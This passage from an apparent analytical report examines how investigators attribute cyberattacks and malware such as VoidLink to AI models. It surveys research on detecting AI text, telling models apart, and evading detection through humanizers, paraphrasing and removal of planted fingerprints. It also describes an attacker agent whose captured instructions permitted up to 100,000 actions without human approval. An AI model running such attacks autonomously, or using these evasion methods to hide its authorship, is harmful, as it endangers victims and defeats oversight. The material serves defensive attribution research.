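*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The attacker used valid credentials found in publicly accessible storage to enter a victim's account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing platform, and had administrator rights eight minutes later. During the rest of the attack, which lasted just under two hours, the attacker copied data, ran AI models at the victim's expense and started an expensive machine suited to training models.

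The attacker also tried to enter other accounts in the victim's organisation, but three of the account numbers did not belong to the organisation. Two were 123456789012 and 210987654321. Brucato and Clark consider this consistent with AI hallucination. But AWS uses the first number as an example throughout its documentation, so a person could have copied it along with a sample command. The second looks like filler that a person might also type. The third may belong to a real outside organisation and could be left over from another target.

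The non-existent repository is better evidence of AI authorship. A script that the attacker stored in the victim's account tried to download training code from a GitHub repository called "training-scripts", supposedly published by Anthropic. No such repository exists, and it is hard to see where a person would have got the address. But a comment beside the line read "if exists", and the script would carry on if the download failed, so running it might not have alerted anyone to the mistake.

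It isn't clear that the script ever ran. It told its user to connect with a key named "claude-training-key", but the key the attacker created was named "stevan-gpu-key". The false address may therefore show only that nobody had corrected a draft.

Other code had Serbian comments, unusually thorough error handling and a success message with a fire emoji. Together, these signs are good evidence that a model wrote at least some of the code, but weaker evidence of which model. The attacker named one session "claude-session", but the name could refer to what the attacker wanted to steal, because the attacker was also trying to get free use of Claude. The models that the attacker ran through the victim's account included four Claude models and others from DeepSeek, Meta and Amazon.

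Brucato and Clark also suggest that the attacker used a language model to make decisions in real time. The attacker first targeted a user called "adminGH", who turned out not to have administrator rights, then changed the code to target another user who did. After five failed attempts to start the most powerful type of machine, the attacker chose a smaller one. An agent reading error messages could have made both changes, but so could a person, with or without a chatbot's help.

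The speed is ambiguous too. Eight minutes would be very fast for someone writing every line from scratch, but not for someone with a prepared script who only had to change a user name. The published timeline, which covers only the main events, lists nothing between minute 11 and minute 58. A gap that long fits a person stopping to think at least as well as an agent working continuously. Without the attacker's prompts, the evidence that AI wrote the code is much stronger than the evidence that an agent chose the steps.

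### VoidLink: one developer who looked like a team

Mistakes drew attention to AI in the cloud intrusion, but VoidLink was so polished that its first analysts thought experts had written it. VoidLink is a framework for keeping hidden, long-term control of Linux servers, especially in cloud services. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (13 January 2026) described 37 plug-in modules and code in several programming languages. It credited "developers" with a high level of technical expertise and reported no real-world infections.

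Three days later, Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) estimated a 70–80% probability that AI had assisted the development. It gave no calculation for the figure but cited identically formatted debug messages in every module, the name "John Doe" in templates for decoy responses, and the version label "v3" on many components, as if someone had applied one template to everything. As evidence of human involvement, it cited deep knowledge of Linux and precise technical comments in Chinese, which had survived because one variant of the malware contained source code. Sysdig concluded that a skilled developer had supplied the expertise and architecture and used AI for routine code.

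Then the developer's mistake provided something close to ground truth. On 20 January, Check Point Research reported in *VoidLink* (2026) that an open directory on the developer's server had exposed source code and planning files. Some were files that TRAE, ByteDance's AI programming environment, creates automatically and that preserve parts of a user's instructions. The developer had given TRAE's assistant an existing code base and referred it to a file of design ideas, then asked for an architecture and a development plan.

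The plan made the human effort look larger by dividing the work among three teams, which almost certainly did not exist, and setting schedules of 20 to 30 weeks. This suggested a well-funded organisation, but Check Point had watched the malware grow much faster than the plan allowed. The earliest planning document was dated 27 November 2025. According to a test report in the files, VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code by 4 December.

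Check Point also found that the code followed the written specifications very closely. When its researchers gave TRAE the same specifications, it produced code with a similar structure and content. They concluded that AI had written almost all of VoidLink, probably under one person's direction. Even with this leak, they identified only the programming environment and not the model family.

The files reveal more about some parts of human direction than others:

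- **Setting the goal:** The developer decided what to build and supplied the starting material.
- **Choosing the steps:** The model turned that material into detailed stages of work. The security company S2W gives the developer more credit, saying that the developer led the planning and the specifications while AI wrote most of the code.
- **Approving the actions:** The published planning files don't settle how often the developer approved individual changes.
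- **Checking the results:** The files include test reports, but a test report doesn't show how much of the code a person read.

Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* adds evidence about whether a person checked the code, drawn from a separate collection of source code for VoidLink's rootkit. Some of it looked like a model's work. A comment labeled a three-line decryption step as decryption, and notes such as "Approach 2" read like a model's reasoning left in the file. But the collection also held about ten successive versions of one component, programs built for particular versions of Linux, and real server addresses. Elastic's researchers inferred that a person had tested the code on real systems and taken the problems back to the model.

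In *VoidLink*, Downing, a researcher at the security company Ontinue, reached a different conclusion from a compiled copy of the program. Its log messages divided the start-up process into numbered phases, but phase 7 was missing and two different functions were both labelled phase 5. Downing suggested that separate prompts had produced the parts, with little human oversight. The faulty numbering is good evidence that nobody tidied the messages, but a person could have tested the program repeatedly without caring how it numbered its phases.

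Downing also argued that professional developers remove debug messages from finished malware. But Downing's file is one of the VoidLink samples that Check Point had already described as apparently unfinished builds, and programmers normally leave debug messages in unfinished work. Unit 42 treats verbose debug logging as a mark of research code.

Sysdig inferred from the malware that AI was involved four days before Check Point published the planning files, so Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) went too far when it claimed in March that the AI involvement had been invisible until the leak. Sysdig was right that AI had helped and that a person was in charge, but it underestimated how much of the design and code came from the model. Inferring from the size and quality of the code that several people had written it was a worse error. S2W expects later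 versions to lose many of the debug strings, which would remove some of the evidence that Sysdig used.

Check Point now recommends assuming that AI may have helped develop any malware, even without visible signs of it. That is a sensible starting point on authorship, but it gives no reason to assume that the malware's operators leave a model in charge of their attacks, because VoidLink's planning files cover its development, not its use.

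### Permission to run alone

Instructions written for an agent, like prompts left in documents, can be much better evidence of how much a human directed an operation than the agent's code. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes a honeypot, or decoy system, that researchers at the security company Symantec set up to imitate an unprotected AI service. Attackers look for such services so that they can run models at someone else's expense. In the summer of 2026, an attacker's agent tried to use the decoy as its model and, as a result, sent it the agent's full instructions.

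The agent's designers had set its goal in advance. The instructions described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including finding targets, stealing credentials and reinfecting systems.

But the honeypot did not execute the attacker's tools, so the capture does not show that the agent ever carried out an attack alone. The figure of 100,000 is a ceiling, and an operator could run the same agent for 20 actions and read every result, or stop it whenever it did something odd. Symantec says only that an operator "can hand the model a goal and let it work." To prove that an operator did this, investigators would need a victim's record of the actions and an operator's or provider's record of whether a person intervened between them.

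### When the threat report is the doubtful evidence

Most people learn about these cases from published reports, which can also contain confabulations. G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (2026) described a file that the German security company received with a link to an article supposedly analysing it as malware. G DATA found that the file was clean. The article gave no hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that lets other researchers confirm they have the same file. It gave identifiers for some browser extensions, but these now led to different files.

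The main problem was that the article gave no hash, so G DATA's analysts couldn't tell whether it was wrong or described another file. They also thought it sounded AI-written and worried that the whole analysis might be AI-generated, but did not claim to have proved it. The style was a reason to read the article carefully, though G DATA's writer had been told that articles written without AI also sounded like AI.

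False reports can also distort estimates of how common AI attacks are. Scholes describes a research paper that called WannaCry AI-powered, though that ransomware outbreak happened in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out. Hutchins said that none of the paper's claims were factual. Its publisher withdrew it, but by then others had cited it and executives had used it to justify security spending. Anyone who estimated a base rate by counting published cases could have counted this false case several times.

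The same problem can arise with accurate reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* repeated Downing's conclusion about limited human review, so it shouldn't count as a second finding. Downing's analysis and Check Point's first report published matching hashes, which shows that they share a file and aren't independent evidence about it. Elastic's researchers knew about Check Point's leak when they wrote, but the source code they collected separately added new evidence.

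## Experiments on telling which model wrote a text or program

Marcus Hutchins claims that code alone reveals which model wrote it. Researchers can test claims like this by having known models write texts and programs, training a classifier to tell them apart, and measuring its error rate on samples it hasn't seen, a figure most threat reports lack. Most of the experiments test whether an AI wrote something or which AI did. One also tested whether a person or a model came up with the ideas, which is closer to the question of human direction.

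### Detectors of AI text

A detector scores how likely it is that an AI wrote a text, and labels the text as AI if the score passes a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts it labels as AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI texts it misses. A higher threshold leads to fewer false accusations against human writers but more missed AI texts.

Several early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. AI text tends to be predictable, but so does the prose of people with a limited vocabulary. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly but wrongly labelled an average of 61% of the TOEFL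 essays as AI, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. This bias would have been a serious problem in investigating influence campaigns, whose operators often write in a foreign language.

Newer detectors learn the difference between human and AI writing from examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes the training of Pangram, a commercial detector. For each human text, a language model writes a "mirror" with closely matching content, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising the topic alone. After a first round of training, the developers run the classifier on a large pool of human writing to find texts that it wrongly flags as AI-generated. They add these texts and their mirrors to the training data and retrain the classifier, which concentrates the training on human writing that looks most like AI writing.

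Outsiders can't always tell how a commercial detector works. The research group Epoch AI describes GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, as relying on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies within a text. But *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero as a neural network trained on human and AI writing.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collected vendors' own accuracy figures, including 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. Independent tests are more informative because they report false positives and false negatives separately. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four models write matching ones. They chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages, which somewhat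 overstates the detectors' accuracy. Even so, an older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre, while no commercial detector wrongly flagged more than 2.4%.

In July 2026 Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and predated ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19 of 495, mostly fiction.

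Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each abstract to its key points and then write a new abstract from them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, combined 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction and other writing. One of them works at Pangram. All four tests included Pangram:

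| Test | Human texts that Pangram flagged | AI texts that Pangram missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0–0.8%, depending on genre | 0–2%, depending on genre and model |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 written from a simple prompt |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8% of rewritten abstracts, depending on model |
| Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% of texts entirely by AI |

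Epoch AI tested the same version of Pangram as Nakajima and Mizuno, but it missed none of the AI texts in one test and up to four-fifths of them in the other. The tests used different models and tasks. Epoch AI's models wrote from a prompt of a few words, whereas Nakajima and Mizuno's worked from a human-written abstract. A false negative rate measured for one combination of detector, model and task therefore can't safely be applied to another.

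Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram flagged 93.5% of the abstracts that GPT-5 rewrote and 0.02% of the human ones. A flag is therefore about 4,700 times as likely on a GPT-5 rewrite as on a human abstract. This likelihood ratio is still about 1,000 for Muse-Glimmer, the Meta model that Pangram missed most often. The 0.02% comes from a single error, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%, which would reduce Muse-Glimmer's ratio to about 180. Even then, a flag on such an abstract is strong evidence that someone used AI. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence, and for Muse-Glimmer its ratio is 0.8, which hardly changes the odds.

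These ratios count any verdict other than "fully human-written" as a flag, including Pangram's intermediate label for AI-assisted text. Pangram gave that label to none of the human abstracts, but counting intermediate verdicts can cause more false flags elsewhere. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted its intermediate "mixed" verdicts as AI and also accepted low-confidence verdicts. Applicants submit several essays, so the chance of at least one false flag is higher for an applicant than for a single essay. Similarly, an analyst who tests 10,000 human posts from a large campaign with a false positive rate of 0.02% should expect about two false flags.

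Detectors also disagree on real texts of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled 500 as AI and 500 as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. In 108 of those cases, only Pangram labelled the article as AI, even though the comparison counted GPTZero's mixed verdicts as AI.

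### When new models arrive

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors and tested them on later models. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the rewrites by most of its new ones, but only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models had changed the most from that of their predecessors.

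Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model version. Together, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text but flagged about 12% of the human abstracts, because they wrongly flagged partly different abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged less than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Before relying on a detector, an investigator should find out whether anyone has tested it on the models available when the operation took place.

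General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. Desai and colleagues gave models one text at a time with a simple prompt, without web access or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. These models also explain their verdicts, but the explanations may not give the real reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before 2022. When the researchers changed every year in 190 texts to 2026, Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on who wrote the prose for at most four of them, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

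### Who had the ideas

Even a correct flag on one of Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts doesn't show who decided what it would say, because people had done the research and written the original. Desai and colleagues tried to separate a text's ideas from its prose. They defined ideas as what the author decided to say, such as the claims, events and organisation, and prose as the words. A person or a model can supply either one, which gives four combinations. A British police officer had Copilot write a victim's statement with a chosen emphasis and purpose, so that statement would largely count as human ideas in AI prose.

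In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified human ideas in 99% of the texts where a model had written the prose, and AI ideas in 98% of the texts that people had written in their own words. On the second group, Opus 5.5 scored 64% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 30%.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring human direction from a finished text. But the texts with AI ideas and human prose came from a collection of stories, which are very different from propaganda. The definition also leaves out much of what directing an operation involves. Desai and colleagues' method could show that a model invented every claim in an article, but a person may still have chosen the target, the political line and the date of publication.

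The same approach can sometimes identify the person who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by very active users of Reddit, a discussion site. Accuracy depended on how familiar the model was with a writer, so an operator who has published little is less likely to be identified. An operator who has posted a great deal elsewhere may be identifiable from the parts of a campaign they wrote themselves.

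### How a classifier names the model

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They used 10,000 answers from each model to train a classifier, built on an existing language model, to identify which of the five wrote a given answer. It correctly identified 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

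They then altered the answers to see which features the classifier needed:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| The original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the layout, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
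| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words reduced accuracy only slightly, so much of what distinguishes the models is how often they use particular words. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". English vocabulary alone can't explain the high accuracy on translations, so the models' texts must also differ in content and level of detail.

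Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each kind of alteration, such as paraphrase or translation. Their accuracy figures therefore apply when an investigator knows how someone altered the text and can make thousands of examples altered in the same way. They don't measure how well a classifier trained on ordinary answers would recognise a paraphrase. Accuracy can also fall a long way when someone deliberately hides a model's style.

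Identifying the exact version of a model is harder than identifying its developer. When Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, they were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well methods identify a text's model family when it comes from a newer version of the model. They used short texts from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, training on the oldest version in each family and testing on the other three. Sun and colleagues' method was 99.6% accurate on the versions it was trained on, but only 72.0% on the later ones, and 65.3% when the kind of text changed as well.

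Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, does better. It adapts five copies of one language model, each to a different family's writing. Each copy gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the unidentified text, given the tokens before it. ATLAS then picks the family whose copy gives the text the highest probability overall. It limits how much any single token can count, so one unusual word can't decide the result. Even with the true family always among the five choices, its accuracy was 84.3% on later versions and 74.3% when the kind of text changed too.

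One reason may be that models released at about the same time resemble each other, even when they come from different companies. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, a detector trained on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company.

Classifiers with knowledge of current models can do much better, but only for some companies' models. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 companies. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies, they were right at most 35% of the time.

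### Programs

Classifiers can tell models apart by their code, even though programming languages leave less room for personal style than prose does. For *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 templates for C programming tasks, such as sorting a list of a given length. They filled in the blanks to make 4,000 tasks and gave each one to eight models, which produced 32,000 programs that compiled. They trained a classifier on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest. Among five models from different companies, it named the right one 95.4% of the time. It also separated two closely related OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with 97.6% accuracy.

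Comments were the strongest clue. When Bisztray and colleagues removed them, the accuracy of one of the simpler classifiers fell from 92.7% to 85.5%, so a good deal of the identifying evidence was in the code itself. These figures are for source code. Compilation removes much of this evidence, so an investigator with only the compiled program should expect worse results.

The test was also easier than a real case. Each template appeared about 13 times for each model with different details filled in, and the researchers removed only identical programs, so most tasks in the test set closely resembled tasks in the training set. Bisztray and colleagues also tried some entirely new prompts with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the classifier chose the right answers with 99% and 100% confidence. This is encouraging, but it covers only two of the models.

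The programs in this experiment were single, unedited answers, unlike real malware such as VoidLink, whose leaked source code a person seems to have repeatedly tested and revised. If an operator combines code from two models with code copied from the internet, a classifier that must choose one author will give a misleading answer.

### An agent's actions

A website can record what an agent does even if the agent leaves no prose or code behind. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models look up information on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the same agent framework. A small script in the web pages recorded each click, scroll and key press, and when it happened. The researchers trained a classifier on these records, without using network addresses or anything the agents wrote.

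The experiment measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of a model's sessions and rarely attributes other models' sessions to it. Scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% by chance. The time between actions was the most useful information for identifying the model.

The agent framework mattered as much as the model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one framework and tested it on another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both frameworks brought it back to between 74% and 81%. Attackers can write or modify their own frameworks, so an investigator may have no matching examples. No person approved each step in the test sessions, and the pauses that approvals would add could make the model harder to recognise. An intruder who works through system commands never loads a web page,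 so this script would record nothing.

All the methods so far are passive, meaning they use only what an operation has left behind. An active method questions a model that is still running. LLMmap, by Pasquini and colleagues, sends an application carefully chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. *AgentTrace* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. An investigator sends the agent test requests and records what the agent passes to its tools, whether each call succeeds, and the type of any error.

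Active methods let the investigator pick questions that models answer differently. But the freight company can't question an agent that has already left its server. The target of a romance scam could question a persona that still replies, though strange questions might warn the operator, who could then switch to another model.

### Mistakes as a fingerprint

Characteristic mistakes could also identify a model. If one model regularly recommends a particular non-existent function and others don't, finding that function in a script would be good evidence that the model wrote it. This is difficult in practice because models often make the same mistakes.

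*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

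A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose an investigator finds a wrong answer that model A always gives, to a question that model B also gets wrong. If B picked at random from three wrong answers, the likelihood ratio in favour of A would be 3. If B gave the same wrong answer as A 60% of the time, the ratio would be only about 1.7. Five such mistakes, if independent, would give a combined ratio of 243 in the first case and about 13 in the second.

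Other tests also found that different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. The study could still group the models by the errors they shared, but it had their answers to about 12,000 questions, while an investigator may have only a few mistakes.

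An open-ended question has far more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so two models are less likely to give the same one by chance. But a model may not repeat its own wrong answer either, as DeepSeek-V3 showed by giving different dates for Kalai's birthday. A mistake can help identify a model only if that model makes it often and others rarely do.

### Inherited style and false names

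Developers sometimes train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This is called distillation. Sun and colleagues found that the student picks up the teacher's style. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 on answers from either Llama or Gemma, and a classifier could tell the resulting students apart with 98.9% accuracy. In another experiment, they trained Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT conversations, and accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

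Ko and colleagues tested six student models whose developers had named the teacher. ATLAS identified the right teacher for all six, assigning it between 63% and 94% of each student's texts. They then tested widely used models with no reported teacher, with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the only options. ATLAS assigned to Claude 94% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85% of those by each of Kimi-K2.6 and GLM 5.2. It assigned 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT. Desai and colleagues similarly found that Kimi K3 was usually mistaken for Claude. The resemblance doesn't prove distillation, since models may also learn from similar public text.

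Whatever its cause, this confusion makes a "Claude" label weak evidence that Claude, rather than Kimi-K2.6, wrote a text. Even if ATLAS assigned every one of Claude's own texts to Claude, the label's likelihood ratio between the two models would be only 1/0.85, or about 1.2. Which model the operator used affects what other evidence an investigator can get. If the operator used Claude through Anthropic's service, Anthropic may hold the prompts, which would be much better evidence of human direction than the text. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, in which case there may be no provider with any records.

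A model's own statement about its identity doesn't resolve the confusion. A model asked for its name produces a likely answer based on its training and instructions. A student model trained on conversations in which the teacher model gives its name could learn to repeat that name. An operator can also instruct a model to use any name, as businesses do when they brand a chatbot. Training on Claude's conversations could make another model both sound like Claude and write "I am Claude", so finding both in a text doesn't provide two independent signs that Claude wrote it.

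### Models missing from the list

Most of these accuracy figures come from closed-set tests, in which the true author is always one of the models the classifier can choose from. Real investigations are open-set, because the author may be a model outside that set. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 artifacts and a classifier that can choose from five models. Those five models wrote 800 of the artifacts, and the classifier labels these with 97% accuracy, so it gets 776 right. Other models wrote the remaining 200, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. Its accuracy across the 1,000 artifacts is 77.6%.

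The errors may be spread unevenly. Sun and colleagues repeatedly left one model out of the training data and checked how the classifier labelled that model's texts. When they left out Grok, the classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers "ChatGPT". Suppose that each of the five known models wrote 160 artifacts, that errors among these are evenly spread, and that the classifier labels 80% of the 200 unknown artifacts "ChatGPT". It would then give that label to 320 artifacts, of which ChatGPT wrote only about 155, so the label would be wrong more than half the time. If the remaining unknown artifacts were spread evenly among the other four labels, each of those labels would still be right about 91% of the time.

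A classifier can reduce the problem by leaving artifacts that look unfamiliar unlabeled. If it set aside 70% of the artifacts from unknown models and 20% of those from known models, it would label 700 of the 1,000. With the same 97% accuracy on known models, about 89% of those labels would be right. The other 300 artifacts would have no label, including 160 from known models.

Recognising an unfamiliar model is difficult. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each of their 14 models out of the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier separated that model's sessions from the others', on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it was left out, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks because the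 classifier tended to label it as one of the models in the training data.

Ko and colleagues' results suggest that when ATLAS has no specialist for a model, it may be least able to recognise this if the model is popular. ATLAS can reject a text if none of its specialists predicts it better than the original, unadapted language model. With specialists only for GPT, Claude and Gemini, it rejected 68% of the texts by Falcon3 and 75% of those by Granite, both little-used models. It rejected at most 0.4% of the texts by any of the seven widely used models from DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi, which also had no specialists. An investigator who gets the label "Claude" for such a text can conclude that it resembles Claude's writing more than GPT's or Gemini's, but not that Claude wrote it.

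## Experiments on removing or imitating the signs

Classifiers can mistake one model for another even when nobody is trying to mislead them. An operator who knows what investigators look for can also remove the signs of AI (evasion) or plant false ones (imitation). Experiments have tested both, mostly by altering text or code of known origin and measuring how much worse the classifiers perform.

### Rewriting text

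In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a model called DIPPER to reword and reorder paragraphs while keeping their meaning. They ran it on text from GPT-2 and set each detector to flag 1% of human text. DIPPER's strongest setting reduced the share of AI text caught by DetectGPT, an early detector, from 70.3% to 4.6%. Detection of a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words, fell from 100% to 57%.

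Those detectors are now out of date, but the defence Krishna and colleagues proposed is still relevant. The company that runs a model stores everything the model writes and searches it for passages with the same meaning as the suspect text. With 15 million texts stored, the search detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages and wrongly matched 1% of human-written ones. According to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), five rounds of paraphrasing can cut the search's accuracy by 75%, though by then the text may no longer mean the same thing. Only the model's owner can run the search, and nobody can if the operator used an open-weight model on a private computer.

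Companies now sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors label it human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested one of them, Undetectable AI, on scientific abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had written or revised. Before humanizing, Pangram missed 14–19% of the abstracts and GPTZero missed 38–44%, partly because many were only revisions of human text. Both detectors caught all 200 unaltered AI texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). After humanizing, both missed at least 96% of the abstracts. If an operator may have used such a tool, a "human" verdict is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

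The same product, Undetectable AI, did worst of 11 commercial humanizers in another study, *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026). Seven commercial detectors gave its output an average 0.13 probability of human authorship, compared with 0.96 for the highest-scoring tool. The two studies used different texts and detectors, and detectors may have improved between them. Neither operators nor investigators can therefore be sure whether a humanizer will work.

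Humanizers also introduce errors. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped a number, a name or some quoted words in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted words, but 10 of the tools also altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. These percentages are rough because each tool was tested on only 20 documents. An investigator could mistake such an error for a confabulation by the model that wrote the original, but it would still suggest that nobody had carefully compared the final version with the original. Some errors look like human typos, such as when an open-source humanizer changed "Champlain Towers South" to "Champlian Towers South".

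Detectors differ in how often they flag rewritten text. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on government texts that the open-source humanizer had rewritten, setting each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human originals. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, flagged 57% of the rewrites. The other four, none of them a current commercial detector, flagged between 5% and 20%.

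### Renaming and reformatting code

Simple disguises work less well on code. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs from 20 models for *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*. Their best classifier told five GPT models apart with 95.8% accuracy. When software replaced the names in the programs with short, meaningless ones, accuracy fell only to 90.0%. Removing comments and layout had nearly the same effect.

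Much of what identifies a model seems to lie in how data moves through its programs, which renaming doesn't change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity in data flow was 0.46 between two GPT-4o programs and 0.11 between a GPT-4o program and a GPT-5 one. But Tihanyi and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, appear to have trained a new classifier on each kind of alteration, so an alteration the classifier hasn't seen might hide the model better. Heavier obfuscation, which can encode text and rearrange a program's logic, reduced accuracy further, though the paper gives no figure. Tihanyi and colleagues also left deliberate imitation of another model's style for future work.

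Disguised code may be easier to attribute when the analyst expects a disguise. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tested whether language models could identify human programmers from code that someone had altered to hide its author or to imitate another. The models were misled much less often when their instructions warned of such changes.

### Fingerprints that developers plant

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model, rather than rely on its natural habits, by training it to give a secret reply to a secret question. If another company later offers a copy of the model as its own, the developer can ask the question and check for the reply.

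Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, most of which plant the fingerprint through training. They played an attacker who has the model's files and offers the model to the public. Their attacks stopped the developer's questions from identifying the model 100% of the time for eight schemes, 94% for another and 65% for the last, with little loss in the model's usefulness. Many of the schemes are vulnerable because a model is unusually certain of a secret reply it has memorised, which lets an attacker detect the reply.

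The scheme that held up best plants a watermark that appears when the model writes about a chosen subject. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that a fingerprint of this general kind survived every attack its developers tried, including paraphrasing. Surviving the developers' own attacks is weaker evidence of security than surviving attacks by outsiders such as Nasery and colleagues, who designed theirs around the weaknesses of each scheme.

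Planted fingerprints are least reliable where investigators most need them, in operations that run on open-weight models, because the operator can remove them. An operator who uses a model through its developer's service can't alter the model to remove the fingerprint, but the developer's records may make the fingerprint unnecessary.

### What a program has to do

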